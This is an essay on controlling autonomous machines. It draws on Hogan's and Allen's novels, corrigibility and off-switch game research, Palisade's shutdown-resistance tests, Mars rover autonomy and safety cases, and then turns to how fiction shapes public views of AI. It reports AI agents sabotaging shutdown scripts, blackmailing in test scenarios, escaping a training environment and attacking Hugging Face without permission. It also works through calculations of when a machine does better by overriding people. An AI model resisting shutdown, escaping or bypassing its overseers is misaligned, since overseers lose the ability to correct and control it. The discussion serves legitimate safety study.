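Outsiders still know much more about the agents than about the managers. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI to understand the models' behaviour. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. The public account of who at the company knew what, and when, comes mainly from the company. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants these investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

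The lawsuit also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

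## Off switches, built-in laws and distance

In science fiction, people usually try to control a machine on another world with either an off switch or built-in laws that should make a switch unnecessary. Both often fail, and distance makes either failure harder to fix.

### Hogan's test of the off switch

In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), people use a space colony to test whether they can still switch off a machine that defends itself. The novel is set in the mid-twenty-first century, when a computer network called TITAN manages much of daily life. Engineers have recently added HESPER, a set of programs that let the network learn on its own.

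In the prologue, a survey team on the Moon wants to reshape some land for an engineering project. According to Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, the team sends TITAN its survey data and asks what resources are available. TITAN goes ahead with the work, aiming a mass driver, an electric catapult that normally throws lunar rock into space, at the ridge in the way. The falling rock nearly kills the surveyors.

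Requiring TITAN to describe its plan and wait for approval would have prevented this. But the network does far too many jobs for people to approve each one, which is partly why they wanted HESPER. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who helped develop the technology, has to advise the government on whether to remove HESPER. Keeping it could lead to something like the lunar accident on Earth, but the network will fall behind without it as the work becomes more complicated.

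Dyer remembers a space station meant for biological research too dangerous to do on Earth, and suggests testing AI the same way. The government takes over an unfinished space colony, names it Janus and puts a new system called Spartacus in charge. In a chapter Baen Books put online, an official explains that about 5,000 volunteers from the armed forces will live there as ordinary colonists would. Officials tell the public only that the station needs design changes, and don't mention the accident on the Moon.

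The experimenters give Spartacus everything such a system might one day have on Earth, including repair drones, an automated factory and the means to improve its own hardware. They plan to interfere with its work, see whether it fights back, and then try to turn it off. According to the publisher's summary of Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), which reprints the novel, the last resort is to destroy the station.

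The layout of Janus favours Spartacus. During a briefing in another chapter from Baen Books, one of Dyer's colleagues explains that the automated factory also houses the backup fusion reactor and the station's power distribution equipment. Anyone who wants to cut the power must therefore enter the factory where Spartacus makes its drones. The NASA team that designed a lunar factory in 1980 expected a signal to its central power supply to stop it, but that factory would not have defended the supply. The same colleague later grumbles about weapons training and asks whether a computer is going to grow arms and legs, but the drones in effect serve as Spartacus's limbs.

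At first Spartacus runs the colony well and people enjoy living there, which gives them a reason not to use the switch. When the experimenters start disrupting its equipment, Spartacus detects only that something keeps interrupting its work, because it doesn't know that people exist. It learns to prevent the interruptions, so each failed attempt to turn it off makes it better at resisting the next. People begin to die. The fighting ends only when Spartacus works out that minds trying to survive are causing the interference, and stops attacking them.

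In a review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, TC (1999) complains that the battle begins so early that Hogan never answers his question about whether AI threatens humanity. But Hogan does answer the narrower question of whether people could switch such an AI off. Nobody on Janus can, and the colonists survive because the AI, Spartacus, changes its mind.

The Janus experiment has problems as a test that Hogan's characters mostly overlook. They deliberately train Spartacus to resist interruption and then test whether it resists, which nobody would do with a network on Earth. A peaceful result would also have been hard to trust, because Spartacus might have behaved well only while it was on the station. When Charles Ofria tested how fast his digital organisms copied themselves, they passed by stalling whenever they were being tested.

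### New laws for a failing planet

Roger MacBride Allen's *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996) are set in Asimov's universe, on a planet called Inferno whose terraforming is failing. Obedient robots are more of a danger in these novels than disobedient ones. They do practically everything for the inhabitants, who have lost the will to look after the planet. They are also poor terraformers, because the First Law forbids them to let anyone come to harm, and nobody can remake a climate without putting someone at risk.

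Fredda Leving, a roboticist, writes a new set of laws.

| | Asimov's Laws | Leving's New Laws |
|---|---|---|
| First | Don't injure people or let them come to harm | Don't injure people |
| Second | Obey people | Cooperate with people |
| Third | Protect yourself, unless an order or the First Law conflicts with this | Protect yourself, unless the First Law conflicts with this |
| Fourth | None | Otherwise, do as you like |

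A New Law robot would never confine people for their own safety, as the humanoids do in "With Folded Hands". But Asimov had already found a loophole in the shorter First Law. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The shorter law permits the robot to let go as long as it expects to catch the weight, and doesn't require it to do so afterwards.

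The Third Law matters more for the off switch. Under Asimov's wording, a robot has to destroy itself if a person orders it to, and in *Caliban* some visitors to the planet give such orders for fun. A New Law robot can refuse them, but it can also refuse its owner or an engineer with a good reason, because the law makes no exception for them.

Leving builds one robot, Caliban, with no built-in laws, to see what rules he would work out for himself. He wakes up standing over her unconscious body and is wrongly suspected of attacking her. Like every human on Inferno, he has nothing in his brain that prevents him from hurting people, and the public fears him for it.

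In *Utopia*, a scientist proposes crashing a comet into the planet Inferno to dig a channel for a northern sea. The impact would destroy a city built by the New Law robots, so here the terraforming threatens the machines. One of the two systems that control the planet's recovery is a robot mind with Asimov's Laws. Its makers have told it that Inferno is only a simulation, because it would otherwise be too worried about hurting real people to do its job. Their control over it depends on a lie that gets harder to maintain as the system gets better at interpreting the evidence it receives.

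### Why a machine might resist

TC sums up the premise of Hogan's novel as a chain of probable steps. Intelligence brings self-awareness, self-awareness brings a survival instinct, and the instinct may lead a machine to get rid of threats, including people. AI researchers have an argument that needs neither self-awareness nor an instinct. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, published a version in 2008, and Stuart Russell has since compressed it into the remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In full it goes like this:

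1. A machine has a goal and chooses actions by how much it expects them to further that goal.
2. Its work is unfinished or needs constant upkeep.
3. If people switch it off, less of the work will get done.
4. The machine can predict this.
5. It can make a shutdown less likely, and doing so would set its work back less than the shutdown would.
6. It therefore has a reason to do so, almost regardless of what its goal is.

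Many useful machines don't choose actions in this way. A thermostat controls the temperature without predicting anything, and a rover that works through a list of commands does nothing to make sure it reaches the end. The argument gets stronger as designers give machines goals and let them work out the steps, as NASA did with the Remote Agent. But the Remote Agent had no model of its own shutdown, so it could not have predicted one.

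Giving a machine a limited goal also helps, but not much. A machine that has to dig one trench has no reason to resist being switched off once the trench is finished, though it might still resist halfway through. Terraforming is worse because somebody has to keep the air breathable forever, so the job has no obvious end.

Switching a machine off doesn't always set back its goal. If one digger in a thousand is shut down, the others could still finish the work, and a faulty digger might work better after a repair. So a purely goal-directed machine could accept some shutdowns, or even ask for them. It would have the most reason to resist when people wanted to end the work or change the goal, which is when colonists would need the switch.

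Alexander Turner and colleagues gave "almost regardless" a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which proved that most possible goals favour keeping options open in certain kinds of simple environment. Suppose a machine can reach four final outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If it is equally likely to rank the four in any order, it will rank shutdown first a quarter of the time. With 100 outcomes, it will do so 1 per cent of the time.

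But neither design nor training sets a machine's goals at random, so these percentages don't measure how likely a real machine is to resist. They do suggest that designers can't rely on luck to get a machine that accepts shutdown.

### Paying a machine not to care

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a goal that would make a machine accept being switched off. The *shutdown problem* is how to build a goal-directed machine that lets people switch it off but does not try to cause its own shutdown. The second condition is needed because one simple attempt at a solution produces a machine that tries to get itself switched off.

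In an invented example, a terraforming machine receives 100 points for filling a lake, and it is certain to fill the lake if left alone. Its designers add an off button and have to choose how many points the machine receives for shutting down when somebody presses it.

| Score for shutting down | What the machine has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep people away from the button, because a press would cost it 100 |
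| 150 | Get somebody to press it, perhaps by frightening them, because a press would gain it 50 |
| 100 | Nothing, because it scores the same either way |

The score of 100 illustrates *utility indifference*, a method the philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Designers compensate the machine for exactly what it expects to lose when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because the machine still has no reason to keep the button working. If dust wears through the wire and the machine would lose one point by mending it, it will leave the wire broken. It may also build new machines that have no button.

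This is a serious problem for a self-maintaining machine because every part of it, including its off switch, will need replacing over several centuries, and the machine will decide what to replace. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they considered met all their requirements.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has more recently proposed training machines to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Such a machine would still choose the better of two plans that lasted equally long, but it would not give up anything to postpone a shutdown. He and his colleagues have trained simple programs to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds, a much simpler task than running a planet.

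### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that has the same aim as the person it works for but is unsure what that person wants. The machine moves first. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The machine therefore does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule about obedience, because the person has information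 that it lacks.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, and the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 for the good actions the person allows, minus 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 for the bad ones the person wrongly allows, or about 8.9.

| How sure the machine is | How often the person errs | Act | Switch off | Wait |
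|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 10% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 |

In the last row, the machine does better by bypassing the person. Waiting is still by far the best choice for a machine that is only 60 per cent sure, even if the person occasionally makes mistakes. But a machine that is 99 per cent sure would wait only for someone who erred less than about 2 per cent of the time.

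*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error. The machine's choice still depends on just five numbers. In a simple case like this one, it is enough to know how likely the action is to be good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and how often the person errs in each case.

The last row is a problem only if the machine's confidence is unjustified. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, bypassing the person gives that person a better result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the related idea that a machine which knew exactly what people wanted would not need a switch. But if the machine is 99 per cent sure when the true figure is 60 per cent, it will act, expecting 9.7, and the average result will be −2. Waiting would have brought 4.6. The AI researcher Ryan Carey made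 this objection in 2018, using examples in which the designers had given the machine mistaken assumptions about what people value. Such a machine can study people carefully, become certain of the wrong thing, and stop deferring to them.

Learning weakens the incentive to wait even without such a mistake. As a machine observes people, it becomes less uncertain about them, so it learns less from their decisions. After a few centuries on a planet, it might have learned everything it expects to learn. Sledge, the inventor in "With Folded Hands", could tell the humanoids he was unhappy, but they had already taken this into account.

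### What distance changes

In the original off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and shows that avoiding shutdown can sometimes be the machine's best choice, even if the person reasons perfectly and has the same aims, because the machine has information that the person lacks. More communication between them doesn't always make the machine defer more.

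Because of the signal delay, people on Earth never have current information about Mars. When the planets are farthest apart, a command to stop reaches a rover 44 minutes after the danger that prompted it. Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in 2021, can cover up to about 120 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it could travel about 88 metres in that time. Even at the nearest star, the delay would be more than eight years.

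Old information makes people err more often, which lowers the confidence at which a machine does better by overriding them. Using the same values of +10 and −20, the figures are:

| How often the person errs | Confidence above which the machine does better by acting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 82.4% |
| 50% | 66.7% |

A person who is wrong half the time gives the machine no useful information, so the machine should act whenever acting looks better than doing nothing. These figures also leave out the harm done by waiting. If a dome is leaking, a correct answer that takes 44 minutes may be of little use.

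Engineers deal with the delay by letting rovers make small decisions and keeping the large ones for themselves. Perseverance photographs the ground as it drives, builds a map, and steers around rocks without help. During its first Martian year (nearly two Earth years), it used this system for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it travelled. It can also choose rocks for its laser to study. People on Earth decide where it should go and why, and they set how far it may tilt or slip before it has to stop.

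In December 2025, NASA let AI plan some of the Perseverance rover's routes. According to a January 2026 account by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, engineers gave orbital photographs and slope data to Anthropic's Claude models. The AI identified bedrock, boulders and sand ripples and planned a route as a series of points. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The AI did its planning on Earth, so engineers could check the plan despite the delay. They ran the commands on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything. They also made small changes after looking at ground-level photographs that the AI had not seen. The rover still used its own system to avoid obstacles along the way. Nobody had a comparable chance to review and reject TITAN's plan.

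A rover that detects a serious fault usually stops and waits for instructions. This works because a stationary rover harms nobody, even during the roughly two weeks every couple of years when the Sun is between Earth and Mars and NASA stops sending commands. A colony's air plant could not stop for that long. Like a dangerous machine, it may keep running after a fault, because that may be the safe response.

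A designer could reverse the off switch, so that the machine works only while it receives regular permission from Earth. Nobody would have to reach a machine that had stopped responding to commands, since it would shut down by itself. But a broken aerial would also stop the machine, and the colonists would suffocate. It would probably be better if the machine needed regular permission to dig new ground or build copies of itself, but not to keep the air breathable. Under such a rule, HEPHAESTUS, which builds robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, would have stopped soon after GAIA's death. The greenfly would have stopped too, if their makers had given them the rule and they had copied it accurately.

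Colonists could also keep a switch themselves, which would remove the delay once they arrived. Somebody would then have to decide which colonists may use it, and the machine would have to recognise them. If anyone could reach the switch, a saboteur could use it to kill everyone.

### Do AI models accept being switched off?

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. It gave the models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. After a few problems, a message warned that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The models could edit the script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 7 runs out of 100, despite instructions to allow itself to be shut down.

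Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions conflicted, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they added that accepting the shutdown took priority, all the models they tested complied. Palisade's longer paper that September, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, confirmed that the wording mattered a great deal. But some models still interfered when told not to, and in some versions of the test the rate of interference reached 97 per cent. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction if it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

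The results fit the argument about unfinished work better than they fit a fear of death. A model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, much as o3's successors treated the rules of METR's tests. But Palisade found more resistance when the instructions said the model would never run again, so the permanence of a shutdown may also matter. In other invented scenarios, models have tried to blackmail people who planned to replace them.

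Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tested models also didn't need much ingenuity, because Palisade had left the script where they could edit it. An ordinary computer process ends when its owner cuts the power. The greater concern is a model that copies itself elsewhere, hides what it is doing, or makes itself too useful to switch off, and a test with one script can't measure any of these.

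A stopping system can also fail when the machine doesn't resist, as one allegedly did at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. In the two hours before reviewers stopped that training run, a signal could have travelled to Mars and back at least twice.

### Pauses and safety cases

An AI company can reach its machines in less than a second, but it is less certain that it will choose to stop them. At the start of 2026, this was looking less likely. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

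The attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved, at least for a while. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

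The companies have shown that they can stop, but these pauses were short and voluntary, and most came after something had gone wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more in an essay on 12 September, including outside evaluators inside AI companies and an agreement among companies on the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself over safety concerns. His example supports Amodei's call for an agreement just as well, because a company that stops alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't stop.

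A pause also needs a rule for ending it. One proposal, borrowed from other dangerous industries, is to require a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument, and a regulator must accept it before the platform can run. Under such a rule, a machine stays off until somebody justifies turning it on, without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous.

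*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments an AI company might use to show that its system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even if it could do harm, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Most of these arguments would fail for Spartacus. Its makers deliberately gave it the tools to do harm, and its controls fail when they test them. They eventually learn that it will spare people, but only by letting it kill some of them first.

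The argument from inability gets weaker as AI models improve, so companies will increasingly have to rely on controls and good behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate. A model that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over, and the people writing the case usually work for the company that wants to pass. OpenAI's condition for resuming training in September has a similar weakness, because only OpenAI has to be confident.

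## What the stories teach readers about real machines

Voters and legislators could demand more than a company's confidence in its own safeguards, and many of them first encountered autonomous machines in fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of the listed films about AI, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. People disagree about whether such stories prepare the public for real machines or mislead it.

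### The case for rehearsal

Engineers learn a lot from accidents, but the first serious accident in a colony's air plant might leave nobody to learn from it. A story lets people go through the failure without anyone dying, and it makes an abstract fault concrete. "Misspecified goal" means little to most people, but anyone who has watched "Smile" can see what an order to keep people happy leaves out. They may then ask what a real order leaves out while there is still time to change it. Stories can also reach people who will never read a technical paper but who vote or will have to live beside the machine.

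Pintér's (2026) Hungarian review of English-language research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, describes several scholars who hold some version of this view. Sherryl Vint argues that science fiction reminds people that they shape the future whenever they decide how to use a technology and who should benefit from it. Lyman Tower Sargent treats dystopias as warnings to people who can still choose better. Luke Goode concedes that stories about AI often distort the technology, but thinks the public needs them to make sense of such an abstract subject. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws a similar lesson from *The Terminator*.

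Strange Horizons describes the novelist and political scientist Malka Older's idea of "speculative resistance", in which a writer imagines a radically different arrangement so that people who have been offered two options start asking for others. For example, someone who thinks a dangerous machine must be either running or switched off might not consider one that needs permission to dig but not to keep the air breathable.

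Some professionals have drawn on fiction in their work on real machines. Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw" to warn about automation, and the NASA team that designed a lunar factory cited Hogan. But when Omar Mubin and colleagues searched computing papers for 18 famous fictional robots, they found only 121 mentions in 102 papers, with more in philosophical papers than in technical ones. Researchers apparently refer to these robots more often when discussing machines than when designing them.

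Rehearsal helps only if the real failure resembles the imagined one. People who have practised for a different emergency may be slower to notice what is going wrong.

### The case for misdirection

A frightening film needs an opponent that the audience can see and hate, so film-makers tend to give the machine a body, a mind and a motive. Viewers remember these better than the fault that started the trouble, and come to expect a dangerous AI to be conscious, angry and made of metal. They may therefore overlook software that pursues its goal with no feelings about anyone, and the careless company that sold it. They may also conclude that real machines are nothing to fear because none seems to hate them.

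In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) argues that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence", a distinction Russell and Yudkowsky also make. Eden says that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligent machines reject the robot uprising, yet critics keep attacking film plots instead of the researchers' arguments. But he thinks some stories have greatly improved people's understanding of AI's risks, and he prefers the subtler machines of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* to those of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

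Isabella Hermann, whose work Pintér also summarises, argues that humanoid robots and machines that become conscious distract people from government surveillance, biased software and companies that exploit workers. Jennifer Chubb and colleagues conclude from research with experts that the dominant stories about AI mislead the public. Ed Finn, writing in the *New York Times*, called the fear of killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how AI systems should work. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* examines the limits of common stories about AI, including factual ones.

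Eden and Hermann agree that the public is watching for the wrong thing. Eden is worried about what superintelligent machines might do, while Hermann is worried about what people are already doing with AI.

The argument fits a few famous images better than it fits the fiction. Lem's flies and Reynolds's greenfly are not malicious, and *Horizon Zero Dawn* is largely about a careless owner. Even Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, is a poor example of pure malice. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is closer to Omohundro's argument about shutdown, though the metal skeleton is easier to remember than the motive. Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues sorted 115 AI systems from science-fiction films into four types, including infrastructure. Pintér compares this variety with Chubb's complaint and suggests that either the experts haven't noticed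 it or the media keep repeating a few typical examples. If the media are responsible, picture editors may mislead people more than novelists do.

### Is fear of AI a cultural habit?

Some researchers think fear of AI depends partly on the stories a culture tells. Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues compared how American and Chinese newspapers covered the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese press treated the program less as a threat. The researchers attribute this partly to China's history of science fiction, which has no tradition of AI apocalypse.

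Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and found that the balance of excitement, worry and other reactions to AI differed between countries. But countries also differ in wages, politics and experience of technology, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fiction.

The cultural explanation can also become an excuse. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers, described a "sci-fi alibi", in which scientists blame science fiction for public fears about a technology to avoid addressing those fears. But someone who learned to fear runaway machines from a film may still be right about them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews with experts on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.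 Evidence can bear on both, whether or not fiction influenced them.

### Effects on fear

People on both sides often confuse three effects. A story may frighten a reader, change her beliefs about how machines work, or change which policies she supports. Each can happen without the others. A reader could finish "Autofac" with a better understanding of automatic factories and no new fears, and a viewer could be terrified by *The Terminator* but support the same policies as before.

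The best-known experiment on fear and opposition dates from 2013, when the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had YouGov ask a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. They also asked respondents which films and series on a list they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before the ones about weapons and half answered it afterwards, to test whether a reminder of science fiction would change their views.

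Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted fans. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than those who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

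People who already distrust armed robots may enjoy films that fit their views, which could explain the link between heavy science fiction viewing and opposition to these robots. Viewing wasn't randomly assigned, so the link doesn't show that films cause opposition. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of a cause, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample.

Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans who oppose these weapons are worried about the weapons themselves. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people can learn something from a film and forget where they learned it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *tom clancy novels shaped american foreign policy* (2018) quotes the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who argue that audiences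 build "synthetic experiences" out of fiction, which then mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out. If four people in five have seen at least one film about AI, there are also few people left to compare them with.

Later surveys have had mixed results. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans in 2015 and found that those who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, even after accounting for age and other differences. In 2022, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who often discussed technology supported it less.

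Science fiction doesn't seem to put its fans off terraforming. Researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 and found that people who felt more absorbed in science fiction were more likely to support terraforming and to expect it to happen. Following science news predicted support about twice as strongly as absorption in science fiction did. The researchers didn't ask about the machines that would do the work, and their results can't show whether people got into science fiction before they came to support terraforming.

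### Effects on understanding

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The researchers asked those who had heard of AI to describe it to an imaginary friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. The researchers worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about armed machines and overlook biased software.

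They then asked about eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Felt concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen "our" military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
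| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |

Cave and colleagues call the last idea "Uprising", but respondents saw only the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Both someone thinking of Skynet and someone who had read Eden on indifferent machines could agree with that. The misdirection argument depends on whether people expect malice, and we can't tell that from these answers.

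The survey gives little evidence of where people's ideas about AI came from. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, which the researchers say is too few to support any conclusion. The survey is also out of date as a picture of public knowledge, since most people then had never talked to a capable chatbot.

There is better evidence that a film can change how well people think they understand a machine. Psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Afterwards, those who had seen the robot film had a clearer, though not necessarily more accurate, idea of what humanoid robots are. In a study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues, by contrast, meeting a real robot brought people's hopes and fears closer to what the robot could actually do.

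Audiences are sometimes less gullible than the misdirection argument suggests. Emmy Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People often mentioned science fiction, but usually as a joke, a comparison or a quick way to express a worry they already had. They seldom used it as a source of facts.

### Comparing fictional machines with an AI model

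Stories can mislead readers about real machines only if those machines differ from fictional ones. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) of Google DeepMind tried to measure that difference in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They used a language model to list 824 works, including films, novels and 95 scientific books, and to recall the moments when a machine made an important decision. The model turned these moments into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, which included what the machine did in the story and some better and worse alternatives.

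Three people then labelled 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable. This small sample came from six works, including *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with no rules and with various "constitutions", written rules included in its instructions. They also repeated each test after telling the model to swap good and bad.

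| What the researchers compared with the human labels | Agreement | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The machines' decisions in the stories | 21.2% | Does not apply |
| Random answers | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini with no written rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, which a model had revised once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from the stories, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

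The fictional machines did much worse than chance because writers need their machines to choose badly. The plot of *2001*, for example, depends on the ship's computer, HAL 9000, refusing to open the door when the astronaut asks. The 21.2 per cent figure is also presumably based on no more than 51 decisions, one for each question.

The gap between 79.4 and 95.8 per cent may not be due to written rules alone, because the researchers asked the model a different question in each case. Without rules, it had to say whether an answer was desirable, while with rules it had to say whether the answer broke them, which is usually easier. The gap is also small in absolute terms, at 150 correct answers out of 189 against 181, and the revised Three Laws beat Asimov's own by only nine answers. After the swap, the revised Laws did worse than guessing. The long list of rules held up much better, but it runs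 to about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

The model also got some plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches nuclear weapons to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. The researchers argue that a changed plot can still pose a useful dilemma, which is fair for a test of judgement but less so for a claim about what science fiction contains. Because the model had already learned these stories, the questions may also have been easier for it than new ones, even though the researchers left out the characters' names.

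A language model also classified why fictional machines make bad decisions, using 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8 per cent, followed by cold calculation of the greatest good, conflicting goals and poor judgement of risk. Malice was not among the ten most common. These labels may also contain mistakes, but they are evidence against the idea that science fiction mainly teaches people to expect hatred from machines.

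Because Gemini understood what people wanted in these dilemmas, Sermanet and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that a generally capable AI is unlikely to misread its orders the way fictional machines do. They say their results also make it unlikely that a machine told to make paperclips would turn everything, including people, into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment.

Those results show that the model can recognise a bad action when asked to judge a description of one. An AI agent at work has to notice for itself that it faces a moral decision, often in the middle of a long task, when the forbidden action may be the quickest way to finish. The model also gives up nothing by writing "open the door" in a test. The agents that knowingly attacked Hugging Face without permission might well have labelled the same attack "undesirable" in a questionnaire.

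Developers and researchers use *alignment* to mean how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Sermanet and colleagues use it to mean agreement with their three labellers, which is much easier to measure. They acknowledge that a model could still deceive people or disable its oversight, and that nobody should use their rules in a real robot without careful review. One rule that the model drew from *R.U.R.* barred a robot from starting violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". An automatic revision removed this exception, which Radius could have used.

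### Effects on policy

Fiction has influenced at least one real policy. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his senior general whether anything like that could really happen, and a week later the general told him that the problem was much worse. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film had shown a real weakness, and officials dealt with the intruder rather than the computer's failure to tell a game from a war.

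One president's question is weak evidence of how films affect the public. James Bingaman and colleagues found in 2021 that Americans' views on supporting or banning AI changed depending on whether a text presented it as progress or as a Pandora's box. The texts were shown with pictures, some of them from films, so the experiment can't show how much the films contributed.

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a useful test of whether science fiction influences policy, because its organisers named it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. In an earlier article on her survey work, she reported that support for a ban was the same whether or not the question used the campaign's name. The phrase did seem to affect press coverage, but press attention does not by itself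 secure a treaty. She concluded that campaigners were directing a fear people already had, not creating it.

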